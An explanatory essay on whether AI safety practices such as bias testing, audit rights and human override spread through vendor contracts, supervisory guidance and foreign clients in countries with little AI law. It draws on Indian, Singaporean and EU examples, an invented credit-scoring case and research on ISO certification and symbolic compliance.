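# How safety norms spread through procurement contracts where AI law is thin

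## How a contract can stand in for a missing AI law

A contract between a firm that buys artificial intelligence (AI) and the firm that sells it can include duties that a legislature might otherwise impose, such as testing the system before use, documenting how it works, reporting failures, or having a person who can overrule its output. In a country without a general AI law, those terms may be the most specific AI rules that apply to either firm. The European Union and the Australian government have drawn up model AI clauses for buyers. *Contract clauses*, the Open Contracting Partnership's guide for public purchasing teams, lists these clauses alongside templates from bodies such as the GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies.

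A contract binds only the parties who sign it, while a statute binds every firm within its scope and has a public body to enforce it. If the seller breaks a term, the buyer can withhold payment, claim damages or end the contract, but nobody makes the buyer do so, and a buyer who likes the product may see no reason to. People affected by the system, such as a rejected loan applicant, are usually not parties to the contract and usually cannot enforce its terms.

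A safety practice is something a firm does to prevent harm from AI, such as testing, monitoring, human review or incident reporting. A written policy that promises monthly tests doesn't count as a practice unless the firm runs them. Transmission happens when one party's requirement leads another party to change its practice. If the firm instead adopts the rule on paper while its daily practice stays the same, sociologists of organisations call this decoupling.

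### Where AI law is thin

A thin-law jurisdiction is a country or level of government with no binding general statute on AI. Other laws and sector rules usually still apply there.

India is a clear example of a country without a general AI law, though perhaps not for much longer. In July 2026 S Krishnan, the senior civil servant at its IT ministry, said that the time had probably come for separate legislation. In October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI's risks now warrant a law, months after the government had judged a cross-sector law unnecessary at that stage, as EconoTimes reported in *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month of 8 October. The ministry still had not published it on 6 December and attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to the Hindustan Times' *MeitY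 cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). A consultation paper comes well before a bill, so Indian firms will be buying AI without a general statute for some time.

Some Indian law already applies to AI. The Information Technology Act of 2000 and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 both cover businesses that use it (India Briefing, *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses*, 2026). In February 2026 the government also tightened its rules on synthetic content, requiring online platforms to take down a deepfake within three hours after a court or competent authority flags it (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). These rules deal mainly with personal data and online content, so the contract has to cover much of what a buyer would want to know about an AI tool, such as how its maker tested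 it.

Singapore has no general AI statute either, and relies more on its sector regulators. In the United States, Congress has passed no general AI law, but several states have passed AI laws. The federal statute against discrimination in lending also applies whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision.

### Three channels

Where AI law is thin, requirements about AI reach firms through vendor contracts, supervisors' guidance to licensed firms, and foreign clients' demands.

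Whether a buyer sets its own terms in a vendor contract or accepts the seller's depends partly on the product. A buyer of a customised system can put its requirements into the contract. An off-the-shelf system comes with the vendor's licence, an example of standard terms, which a vendor offers to all customers with little or no negotiation. The Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers of these systems to compare the licence with their own needs and look for gaps. Many AI companies also use the contract to bind buyers to a usage policy, a set of rules on what customers may do with the AI.

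Supervisory guidance states what a regulator expects of the firms it licenses. It is not a statute, but examiners check whether firms follow it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and take effect a year later, with room to phase them in, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). MAS does not license the software companies that sell AI to banks, but it reaches them indirectly by holding banks accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, as CNA reported in *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

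A bank in that position has a reason to pass the burden to its vendors. When MAS published its draft in November 2025, the law firm Bird & Bird told financial clients, in a briefing titled *Singapore*, to expect demands for due diligence on vendors, contractual protections, contingency plans and continuing oversight. The draft also covered fairness, human oversight and testing, according to Simmons & Simmons' summary, *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). A software company that has never corresponded with MAS can therefore find the regulator's views on fairness written into its contract with a bank.

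Foreign clients bring in rules from abroad. Suppose a company in Pune processes insurance claims for a German insurer. The insurer must obey European law, including the EU's AI Act, and probably has a worldwide company policy as well. It can write both into the Pune company's contract, whether or not India has an AI law. But this affects only suppliers that sell abroad, so a firm whose customers are all domestic may never face these requirements.

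### The clauses that bear on safety

Contracts for AI run to many pages on price, ownership of data and intellectual property. Eight types of clause matter most for safety.

| Clause | What it lets the buyer do |
|---|---|
| Documentation | Learn what the system is for, what data went into it and where it tends to fail |
| Testing evidence | Read the vendor's results before relying on the tool, and judge whether the tests fit the buyer's own customers |
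| Notice of model changes | Test a new version again before it reaches customers, or postpone it |
| Incident notice | Hear of a failure in time to stop using the output and to warn the people it affected |
| Human override | Have its own staff reverse a decision or switch the system off |
| Audit right | Inspect the supplier's systems and records, or have its regulator do so |
| Flow-down clause | Reach companies it has no contract with, because the supplier must impose the same duties on its own subcontractors |
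| Exit | Leave with its data and enough time to replace the tool |

The clauses depend on one another. Without documentation, auditors have little to compare the system with. Notice of a model change is worth less to a buyer that cannot leave the contract and so cannot act on it.

Even lawyers who draft for the buyer do not always include the full set. In *Pro-Buyer AI Addendum*, Lutz, Rubin and colleagues provide a template produced in coordination with an American Bar Association task force. It requires the vendor to supply documentation, test for biased output before use, promise that the system will produce none, and pay for losses even when they result from the unpredictable behaviour of its algorithms. The vendor must also carry cyber insurance of at least $5 million per occurrence. The template has no audit right, notice of model changes, human override or flow-down clause, though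 the buyer's master agreement may supply some of these. Still, the template focuses more on who pays for failures than on letting the buyer inspect the system beforehand. A vendor that expects to pay will often take more care, but the buyer has to trust that it has done so.

### A lender, a vendor and a foreign model

In an invented example, a mid-sized Indian lender wants to lend to people with short credit histories. It has some encouragement from the governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, who has said that AI can approve loans that humans would have turned down (TechRadar, *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*). The lender buys a credit-scoring tool from a vendor in Bengaluru. The vendor wrote the scoring software, but it sends each applicant's bank statements to a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model on which other companies build products)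 run by a foreign developer. The model returns a summary of the applicant's income and spending, which the vendor's software turns into a score.

A third-party model is one that a firm uses but another company built or runs. The whole tool is a third-party model for the lender, and the foundation model is one for the vendor.

Now suppose the lender wants assurance that the tool does not turn away sound borrowers because they are women. The vendor takes 2,000 past loans whose outcome is already known, 1,000 to men and 1,000 to women, and has the tool score them as if they were new applications. The tool approves 700 in each group. On approval rates it looks even-handed. But 750 of the men had repaid their loans and 850 of the women had, and the approvals include 675 of those men and 680 of those women. The tool has therefore refused 10% of the men who were good for the money and 20% of the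 women. The same test passes on one measure and fails on another. (It is also silent about people to whom the lender never lent, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.)

The lender can change how the tool treats women only if it signs a clause on bias testing with the vendor, the vendor acts on the clause, someone checks that the vendor has done so, and the vendor passes the requirement on to the developer of the foundation model.

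Signing can fail because the vendor's standard terms contain nothing on bias and the lender is too small or too hurried to insist on a clause. A less visible failure is a clause too vague to catch anything. Lutz and colleagues ask for testing in line with "good industry practice" but name no measure, so a vendor could report only the equal approval rates above. They also define biased output largely by the grounds of discrimination that the relevant law prohibits, so the same words give a weaker clause in a country that prohibits less discrimination. That is a problem for a contract meant to make up for missing law, although their testing duty also covers other harm to individuals, which reduces the problem.

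Once the clause is in force, the vendor needs a person to run the test, loan records that include the borrower's sex, and a manager willing to delay a launch over the result. The lender holds the most relevant records. If it does not share them, the vendor will test on whatever data it has, perhaps from salaried borrowers in large cities, and the figures will describe a different population. The vendor could also run a proper test, find the gap between men and women, file the report and ship the tool unchanged. That would be decoupling, and to the lender it can look exactly like compliance. The template from Lutz and colleagues requires the test before use but not again afterwards, although the promise of no biased output continues.

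Checking costs money and requires people who understand models. The lender may rerun the test on its own applicants, hire an auditor or, most cheaply, leave its audit right unused. Often it will accept an attestation, which is a certificate or auditor's report that a supplier shows in place of direct inspection. An attestation can be honest and still not cover what the lender needs to know. For example, a certificate for information security doesn't cover how many creditworthy women the tool refuses. The lender's supervisor may also take an interest, since the RBI issued guidance on 3 December 2026 that covers models from outside providers, as EconoTimes reported in *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026).

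The foundation model's developer is the hardest party for the contract to reach. Some of the bias may start in that model, which might, for instance, treat irregular deposits as a sign of instability when they are normal for women who run small businesses from home. To find out, the vendor needs test evidence from the developer and notice when the model changes, but it may have no duty to ask for either. The American template defines the "AI System" by default as the vendor's own proprietary technology, and a drafting note mentions other companies' systems only as something the definition could include. If the vendor does ask, the developer can respond by citing its standard terms. If the developer later updates the model, the vendor's earlier test report no longer describes the system in use.

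The lender also cannot easily find a more obliging developer. RBI deputy governor Rohit Jain warned in September 2026 that reliance on a small group of cloud, technology and AI model providers could spread disruptions from one institution to another, according to Business Standard's *Common tech dependencies could amplify financial system risks* (2026). Jain was concerned about financial stability, but having few providers also makes any buyer's threat to leave less credible.

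All four links must hold, so modest weakness in each adds up. If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 41% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because the links are probably not independent: a lender that bargains hard over the clause is also more likely to check that it is followed.

When the chain does hold, other people may gain as well. If the vendor ships the repaired software to every customer, women who apply to other lenders also benefit from the clause. This is spillover, where a protection given for one group of customers or one market also reaches others. A contract can block spillover. Lutz and colleagues give the buyer exclusive rights over any custom version of the service and bar the vendor from using its custom training data or algorithms for anyone else. Buyers have good commercial reasons for this, but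 if the repair counts as custom work, only the lender that paid for it can use it.

The most hopeful view is that buyers' demands do spread safety norms, because a vendor that has built a test or an override for one exacting customer will tend to keep it for the rest. Sceptics reply that contracts spread paperwork more than practice, since signing and filing documents takes less effort than checking compliance. Others think contracts work when a supervisor examines whether the buyer has used its rights. Still others think the stronger party decides which norms spread, so a large developer can impose its terms on customers more easily than a small lender can impose its own on suppliers.

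## The view that buyers' demands spread safety norms

The hopeful view rests on four claims. Large buyers face strict rules, or would suffer reputational damage if an AI tool they used went wrong. They write safety requirements into their contracts to protect themselves. Suppliers accept the requirements because they want the business. And a supplier that has met them for one customer finds it cheaper to apply one standard to all its customers than to maintain several. If all four are true, a borrower in a country without an AI law may get a credit score from a properly tested system because a bank in Frankfurt required the test.

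The claim about cost matters most for people in jurisdictions with little AI law, because if it is false, a supplier can meet its foreign client's demands and carry on as before at home.

### From California to Brussels

Political scientists worked out this mechanism long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel described what became known as the California effect. California has led the United States on car emission standards since the early 1970s. A carmaker that wants to sell in such a large market has to build cleaner cars, and once it has paid for the engineering, it has less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere. Trade can therefore raise standards towards those of the strictest large market, whereas many critics of globalisation expected it to lower them.

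The evidence is better for cars than for pollution in general. Perkins and Neumayer, in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders*, found signs that developing countries adopt stricter emission standards when they export cars and car parts to countries that have them. But when Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking*, compared what American states' industries spent on reducing pollution of all kinds between 1977 and 1994, they found at best a minor role for California. This is roughly what one would expect, because an exported car takes its exhaust system with it, while the factory's smoke stays behind. Some AI safety practices also travel with the product, since a model retrained to remove a fault lacks that fault wherever it runs. Others, such as having a person review each refusal, don't necessarily travel with the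 model.

The law scholar Anu Bradford makes the European version of the argument in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Bradford argues that the EU can set standards for much of the world without a treaty, in fields such as antitrust, privacy, health and the environment. The de facto effect occurs when companies that must follow an EU rule in Europe choose to follow it everywhere. Some of them then lobby for similar rules in other countries, where their competitors do not yet bear the cost of compliance. The de jure effect occurs when governments there adopt such rules.

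Five conditions have to hold. The market must be too large for companies to abandon. Its regulators must be able to enforce rules, and its politicians must be willing to make strict ones. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. The product must also be indivisible, meaning a company cannot cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

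AI seems to meet the conditions about market size and consumers. A lender in Milan has to lend to people in Italy, and no developer can move those borrowers to a country with softer rules. Regulatory capacity is harder to judge, because enforcement of the EU's AI Act has barely begun. The EU's willingness to be strict has already weakened somewhat, as the Act's timetable shows. Indivisibility is the most doubtful of the five conditions, since a software company can often change what a customer gets by changing a setting.

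### How the AI Act reaches a supplier in Lagos

*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines how the Act affects firms in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. All four countries have data-protection laws, financial regulators and a national AI strategy or policy framework, but a firm cannot learn from any of these how the European rules apply to it.

The Act sometimes applies to foreign firms directly. Article 2(1)(c) covers companies outside the EU if someone inside the EU uses their system's output. A Nigerian company whose credit scores inform a European lender's decisions may therefore have legal duties of its own. The Act does not give a detailed test of what counts as use, so it is unclear whether it applies when, for instance, a European head office can see an African subsidiary's scores on a shared dashboard.

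A client can also make demands by contract, whether or not the Act covers the supplier. Okoro and Radeljić expect a European bank to ask for test results, known limitations, information about data, logs, help with incidents and notice of changes. In practice, suppliers may need to be able to provide all this to win or keep European customers. They add that a firm may face questions from its own supervisor or investors even when its legal position is uncertain.

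The Act requires some of these contracts for high-risk systems. Under Article 25, the provider of such a system and certain of its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply. A company in Nairobi that only labels training data could have to sign such an agreement, even though labelling data does not make it a provider.

Much African business falls outside these rules. The Act generally treats credit scoring as high-risk but expressly excludes fraud detection from that category. If a bank in Cairo buys a European tool and uses it only on Egyptian customers, that use alone does not bring the bank under Article 2(1)(c). The bank may still receive the vendor's European documentation, which is useful, but nobody has to check how the tool treats Egyptians.

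Okoro and Radeljić worked from public documents and hypothetical business scenarios. They interviewed nobody and read no confidential contracts, so they can explain why European clients would make these demands but not how often they do. They also urge clients not to require "full AI Act compliance" from every supplier regardless of its role.

They also treat the high-risk duties as having applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Article 25 duty to make written agreements is one of the high-risk rules, so it is postponed too.

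For long contracts, the delay probably postpones the pressure but removes little of it. A three-year contract that starts in January 2027 will have more than two years left when the rules on credit scoring begin, so a careful buyer will want the clauses in it from the start. The buyer of a one-year subscription can wait until renewal to ask for them.

The delay does weaken a buyer's bargaining position. A client that asks a year early can't point to a legal duty when the supplier objects to the cost, and may have to pay for the work itself. Suppliers may also put off anything expensive because they suspect the EU will move the date again. But European banks already have to control their technology suppliers under rules on outsourcing and digital resilience, so some of the demands would continue even if the high-risk rules never arrived.

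### What buyers write down

A buyer with a reason to demand safety still has to write that demand into the contract. Until recently, even the organisations writing AI principles paid little attention to procurement. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant collected 634 programmes of AI "soft law" from 2001 to 2019, meaning principles, strategies and recommendations that set expectations without direct government enforcement. In The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent*, Gutierrez reports that the word "procurement" appeared in only 44 of them, about 7%.

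Those programmes yielded 86 relevant statements. Government bodies issued 48% of them alone and another 40% jointly with other organisations. Some 72% addressed people within the issuer's own sphere of influence, and 22% addressed outsiders, so governments were mostly telling themselves how to buy. Two-thirds of the statements concerned better purchasing processes, 27% concerned the protection of rights, and 17% treated procurement as a way to speed up technology, as when France said that its purchasing should support European industries. These shares overlap because a statement could have two purposes. The count stops in 2019 and would surely be higher now, but it covers statements, not signed contracts, so a higher count would not by itself show that buyers had changed their terms.

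The EU's model clauses for AI procurement are a more serious attempt. A group of public buyers developed them with the European Commission's support and published the latest version in March 2025. The clauses are voluntary, and buyers attach them to a larger contract that covers matters such as price and delivery. Their drafters meant them to serve until the AI Act fully applies, and the postponement has extended that period.

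There are two versions, which Alex Wall compares article by article in a guide for the Oregon State Bar. The full version has 21 articles and is for high-risk systems. The light version has 15 and is for other systems that could still endanger people's health, safety or rights. Both require the supplier to manage risks, check its training data, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Only the full version requires a formal assessment before delivery and lets the buyer audit at any time during the contract. But the light version requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions and to cooperate when the buyer assesses the system's effect on fundamental rights, while the full version makes both duties optional.

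A private lender in Pune or Nairobi could copy either version for free. Wall says the clauses are rapidly becoming a source of best practice for private contracts, but the support for this is remarks by law firms that private buyers may find the clauses useful. The guide gives no count of buyers who have used them.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, thinks that a buyer who copies the EU's model clauses for AI procurement will be disappointed. *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* (2025) points to Article 8, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which leaves the actual requirements to two annexes, one blank and the other nearly so. The result is an "empty shell", and the official commentary on the clauses gives buyers little help with filling it.

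Sanchez-Graells finds the same weakness in a set of clauses from the Society for Computers and Law, a British association. Even the customer-friendly version measures many of the supplier's duties against "Good Industry Practice", much as the American template by Lutz and colleagues does. The parties have to define the phrase themselves, so a supplier can accept a contract that looks generous to the customer and use the definition to remove most of the customer's protection.

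Leaving the annex blank has some merit, because a credit score and a chatbot need different measures of accuracy, and no drafter in Brussels could supply both. The Indian lender in the earlier example needs only one sentence, stating that among past borrowers who repaid, the tool's refusal rate for women may not exceed its rate for men by more than two percentage points. The vendor's tool refused 20% of those women and 10% of those men, so it would fail.

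But someone at the lender has to know enough to write that sentence, and the vendor has to accept it. A European buyer will eventually be able to draw on the AI Act and its accompanying technical standards. A buyer elsewhere can borrow those standards, but the vendor is free to refuse them. Sanchez-Graells wants governments to set binding requirements that contracts can refer to. Jurisdictions with little AI law have few such requirements, so the objection is most damaging where contracts are supposed to replace the law.

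### Whether suppliers want the business enough

The best evidence on how suppliers respond comes from environmental management, not AI. ISO 14001 is a voluntary standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. A certified firm must have a written environmental policy, set targets, train staff and submit to regular outside audits. It must also commit to obeying the law and to continual improvement, but the standard sets no pollution limits of its own. Like many AI contract clauses, it prescribes a process intended to improve results without requiring a particular result.

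Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom*, followed 108 countries over seven years to see whether the standard spread through trade. They found that trade encouraged firms to adopt it if their country's major export markets had adopted it, but that exporting a lot was not enough on its own.

Berliner and Prakash (2013), in *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*, extended the work to 129 countries between 1997 and 2009 and estimated the size of the effect. They gave each country a score for its export ties, calculated as

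export context = sum over all destinations of (certified sites in the destination × share of the country's exports that go there).

If a country sends 60% of its exports to a place with 10,000 certified sites and 40% to a place with 500, its score is 6,000 + 200 = 6,200. If the shares were reversed, the score would fall to 4,300, even though total exports would be the same. The model then relates the score to the number of certificates in the exporting country a year later, allowing for income, total trade and fixed differences between countries.

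The effect depended on corruption, which Berliner and Prakash used as a sign of poor regulatory enforcement. In a fairly corrupt country, at about the level of Nigeria or Paraguay in 2009, raising the export score from one standard deviation below the average to one above was associated with 3.27 more certificates. That is about 18% of the median country's 18 certificates, a small increase for such a large change in who a country's customers are. It is less than 0.5% of the mean, which was about 735 because a few countries had tens of thousands of certificates. In countries with little corruption, export ties made no significant difference.

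Their explanation is that foreign buyers judge a firm partly by its country's reputation, so a clean factory needs a certificate to distinguish itself in a country where inspectors take bribes, but not in a well-run one. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes contracts can make up for weak public rules, but corruption and thin law are different problems. Singapore has no general AI statute and very little corruption, so these results suggest that foreign customers should matter least in places like it. The comparison might still work if buyers distrust a country with no AI rules as much as one that fails to enforce its environmental rules, but that is a guess.

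Liston-Heyes and Heyes (2019), in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001*, pooled 20 years of research and found substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. After correcting for it, they still found that exporting had an effect on adoption.

Direct orders from powerful buyers had limited effect in the car industry. In 1999 General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler told their suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates by 2003. Ford's suppliers risked losing their preferred status if they missed the deadline. Delmas and Montiel (2007), in *The Adoption of ISO 14001 Within the Supply Chain*, studied 3,152 car-parts suppliers in the United States, Canada and Mexico and found that only 25% had certificates by July 2003. The rate was somewhat higher among those that sold to the three carmakers, but the difference was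 not statistically significant.

Suppliers were more likely to comply if they had specialised equipment that they could not easily use for another customer, or if they were young firms with a reputation to build. Older, smaller suppliers with looser ties to their customers tended to resist. Certification alone cost from under $50,000 for a small firm to over $200,000 for a large one, so many of these suppliers may have decided that the carmakers were bluffing. An AI vendor that has built a custom tool for one bank resembles the suppliers with specialised equipment, while a company that sells the same subscription to thousands of customers can ignore a single customer's demands.

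The commercial reward for certification isn't obviously large either. *The Impact of ISO 14001 Environmental Standards on Exports* (Blyde, 2021) found that a certificate raised an Ecuadorian firm's chance of becoming an exporter by 0.31 percentage points, a relative increase of about 4%, and that large firms got most of the benefit. It found no evidence that certification increased how much firms exported.

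Some suppliers do pass the demands on. Berliner and Prakash cite a study of Japanese facilities by Arimura, Darnall and Katayama, who found that certified sites were 50% more likely to require specific environmental practices from their own suppliers. These requirements resemble flow-down clauses in procurement contracts.

For buyers' demands to spread safety norms, firms must change their conduct as well as obtain certificates. The most favourable result on this point comes from *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, in which Potoski and Prakash (2014) compared certification with pollution in 159 countries from 1991 to 2005. Certification reduced sulphur dioxide in the air where domestic environmental law was less stringent, and had no effect where it was strict. A private standard therefore partly made up for weak public law. But in the 73 countries with data on water pollution,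 they found no reduction in it. They suggest that firms concentrate on pollution that outsiders can see.

Relying on contracts for AI safety is worrying because buyers cannot see some of the harms. A buyer will soon hear about a chatbot that insults customers. But when a lender's scoring tool rejects a creditworthy woman, she sees only the refusal, and the lender never learns that she would have repaid.

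### One product or several

When a supplier meets a European client's demands, whether anyone else benefits depends on whether it is cheaper to give everyone the same product. Writing while the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively concluded that a de facto Brussels effect was likely for parts of it, especially among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. They expected multinational companies to offer some compliant products worldwide, which their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls "non-differentiation".

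Others have been less optimistic. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Brookings), Alex Engler predicted only a limited Brussels effect. Crum (2025) argues that the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which regulators set provisional rules and revise them as they learn from one another's experience. On this view, foreign regulators and companies will adapt parts of the Act to their own needs, and suppliers will have no single European standard to apply everywhere.

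Few legislatures have copied the EU AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru, which has two AI laws along European lines, and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Safety norms therefore depend more on procurement contracts to spread.

A hypothetical example shows why the de facto effect may be real but partial. A vendor sells a credit tool to a German bank and several Indian lenders. The bank's contract requires the vendor to correct a bias in the model and have a person review every refusal. The correction has a one-time cost of $200,000. Keeping the old model running for the Indian lenders would cost $150,000 a year in extra engineering, so the vendor gives every client the corrected one. Human review costs $2 a case, and the Indian lenders refuse 500,000 applicants a year, so extending review to them would cost $1 million a year. The vendor can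 switch review off for Indian accounts in an afternoon, so Indian applicants get the corrected model without human review.

If this view is right, practices that a vendor pays for once, such as better training data or full documentation, will spread more easily than those it pays for with every customer or every decision. Rights that exist only in the contract, such as audit and incident notice, will not spread unless other customers ask for them. Researchers have measured this kind of spillover for European privacy law, but the AI Act's high-risk duties have not started, so their effect on products elsewhere can only be forecast.

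The corrected model may help Indian applicants less than it seems, because the vendor corrected it with data on German borrowers. The German bank had no reason to ask how the tool would treat a woman in Pune who sells food from home for cash.

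## The view that contracts spread paperwork more than practice

Even if a client asked how the tool treats such a woman, the vendor could answer with a bias policy, a completed questionnaire and a certificate. The client would file them, though nobody had tested the tool on an applicant like her. Sceptics expect contracts to lead to this often, even when nobody lies. Most of their evidence comes from schools, employment law and privacy, so applying it to AI is an inference.

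### Why organisations adopt rules they don't follow

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the classic account of decoupling. They proposed that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and programmes because outsiders expect them. Earlier theories had assumed that these structures exist to coordinate the work, but researchers who studied organisations closely kept finding that people broke the rules and ignored decisions. On Meyer and Rowan's account, a firm needs a safety department to look responsible rather than negligent to insurers, courts and investors, even if the department prevents no accidents.

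General rules often fit particular jobs badly, so following them closely would slow the work, and close inspection would record where the work departs from them. Organisations protect themselves by leaving the work to professionals, keeping goals vague and not examining results closely. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Accrediting agencies, trustees and governments also tend to accept credentials at face value, because that is more stable than relying on inspection. Meyer and Rowan call this a logic of confidence, in which everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. In their example closest to procurement, a defence contractor earns its fee by following agreed procedures even if the product is ineffective.

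Decoupling should be rarer where buyers can judge the output. A client can check an AI transcription tool against a recording, so a vendor with good paperwork and bad transcripts will probably lose that client. Credit scoring is more like schooling, Meyer and Rowan's main example of work that outsiders find hard to evaluate.

Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and society, studied how a legal duty can turn into paperwork. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast on Edelman's articles of 1992 and 1999, employers responded to American civil rights law in many ways, and the responses that spread were those that succeeded in showing effort. Edelman developed this into a general theory in *Working Law* (2016).

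The Civil Rights Act bans discrimination at work but does not define it. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) summarises Edelman's argument that personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap, treating the law mainly as a risk of lawsuits. They wrote policies, opened diversity offices and set up grievance procedures, which other firms copied. Judges then began to accept these structures as evidence that a firm was obeying the law, sometimes even when the firm still failed to hire or promote minorities. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they could show that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. Edelman uses the term legal endogeneity for this whole process, in which the firms a law regulates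 come to shape its meaning.

*Let's Talk* (2019), an article on financial regulation, identifies three factors from Edelman's work that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and intermediaries who interpret the rules. AI contracts can easily have all three. They may use vague phrases such as "good industry practice", the annexes that should set out measures of accuracy may be blank, and consultants and certifiers may advise vendors on what will pass.

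Waldman, a law professor, found the same pattern in privacy after interviewing engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance tools. European data protection law focuses on risks to the people whose data a company holds, but several interviewees described programmes built around risks to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". The interviews show that this happens in large technology companies, but not how often. Waldman accepts that many companies take their privacy structures seriously.

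### Who pays if nobody tests

A firm can also end up with only paperwork because neither party to a contract wants more. The lender wants proof of diligence in case its supervisor or a court asks for it, and the vendor wants the sale. The rejected applicant is not a party to the lender's contract with the vendor or the vendor's contract with the model developer, and the lender never sees the interest it loses by refusing a creditworthy borrower.

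Companies that sell compliance services openly appeal to vendors' desire to win sales. During New York's Tech Week in June 2026, Scytale used billboards and an LED truck to warn startups that a prospective customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report (an accountant's report on security controls) and they didn't have one. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI*, reported that AI startups were losing deals because they lacked these reports. An advertising campaign is poor evidence of how many deals were lost, but it does show that vendors see the report as a way to win sales.

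A vendor that cares only about money will act when

chance of being caught × loss if caught > cost of acting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that testing the credit tool for bias costs the vendor $40,000 a year. If the vendor doesn't test, it has a 5% chance of having to pay damages, which the contract caps at $100,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000, so the vendor does not test. Under that cap, testing would save the vendor money only if the chance of paying damages exceeded 40%. If not testing instead carried a 20% chance of losing business worth $300,000, the expected loss would be 0.20 × $300,000 = $60,000, and the vendor would test.

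The sceptics' case is stronger if the vendor has a cheaper way to keep its customers. Suppose a certificate costs $15,000 a year and reassures customers enough to cut the chance of losing their business from 20% to 4%. That reduces the expected loss by $48,000, for a net gain of $33,000. The vendor would gain only $20,000 from testing, even if testing removed the risk completely. Once customers accept the certificate, the remaining expected loss is 0.04 × $300,000 = $12,000, so a $40,000 test is no longer worth the money.

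None of this accounts for the borrowers' losses. If 8,500 creditworthy women apply in a year, the tool's gap of ten percentage points means it refuses 850 more of them than it would at the men's rate. If each then pays a moneylender an extra $100, together they lose $85,000, over twice the cost of the test.

### What the usual evidence covers

Buyers mostly rely on four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Who checks | What they look at | What the lender still doesn't know |
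|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor questionnaire | Often nobody but the vendor | The vendor's own answers | Whether the answers are true |
| SOC 2 report | A certified public accountant | Controls over customers' data and the systems that process it | Whether the scores are fair |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body | The management system for information security | Whether the scores are fair |
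| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The management system for AI | How this particular model behaves |

Even official checks can rely on self-reported answers. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered Google to have an independent third party assess its privacy programme about every two years. Waldman read the public version of the first assessment, which concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks and cited Google's answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. The FTC had redacted this version, so the assessor may have had evidence that the public could not see. Still, a purchasing manager who sends out a questionnaire without a federal order behind it is unlikely to check more thoroughly.

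An accountant preparing a SOC 2 report examines whether a company's controls are suitably designed and whether they work. The report can cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which is roughly whether the system processes data completely and correctly. A tool that calculates a biased score exactly as designed could do well on all of these.

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, had 96,709 certificates covering 179,877 sites by 2024, according to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). The same summary lists 16 standards, including one with only 26 certificates, but not ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard published in 2023. The survey may simply not have started counting it, but the omission means there is no adoption figure here for the certificate that AI buyers would most like to see.

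ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which it governs its use of AI. *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025), a companion standard containing the rules for certification bodies, lists ISO/IEC 42001 as the "object of certification". The certifier DQS warns that ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself make an organisation compliant with the EU's AI Act.

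The vendor in the example could earn this certificate honestly. It might have a bias policy, a manager responsible for it, quarterly tests and minutes of meetings about the results. If the vendor had chosen equal approval rates as its measure, the tool would pass every test and still refuse creditworthy women twice as often as creditworthy men. A good auditor might question the measure, but the lender could not tell from the certificate whether anyone had.

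In November 2024, Amazon Web Services became the first major cloud provider to announce that it had been certified. The certificate covers four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use foundation models, and Textract, which extracts text from documents. A follow-up audit a year later produced no findings, and AWS presents the result to customers as independent validation. The audit is evidence about how Amazon manages those services, but an Indian lender would still need to find out how often Textract misreads Indian bank statements.

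### When the attestation itself is unreliable

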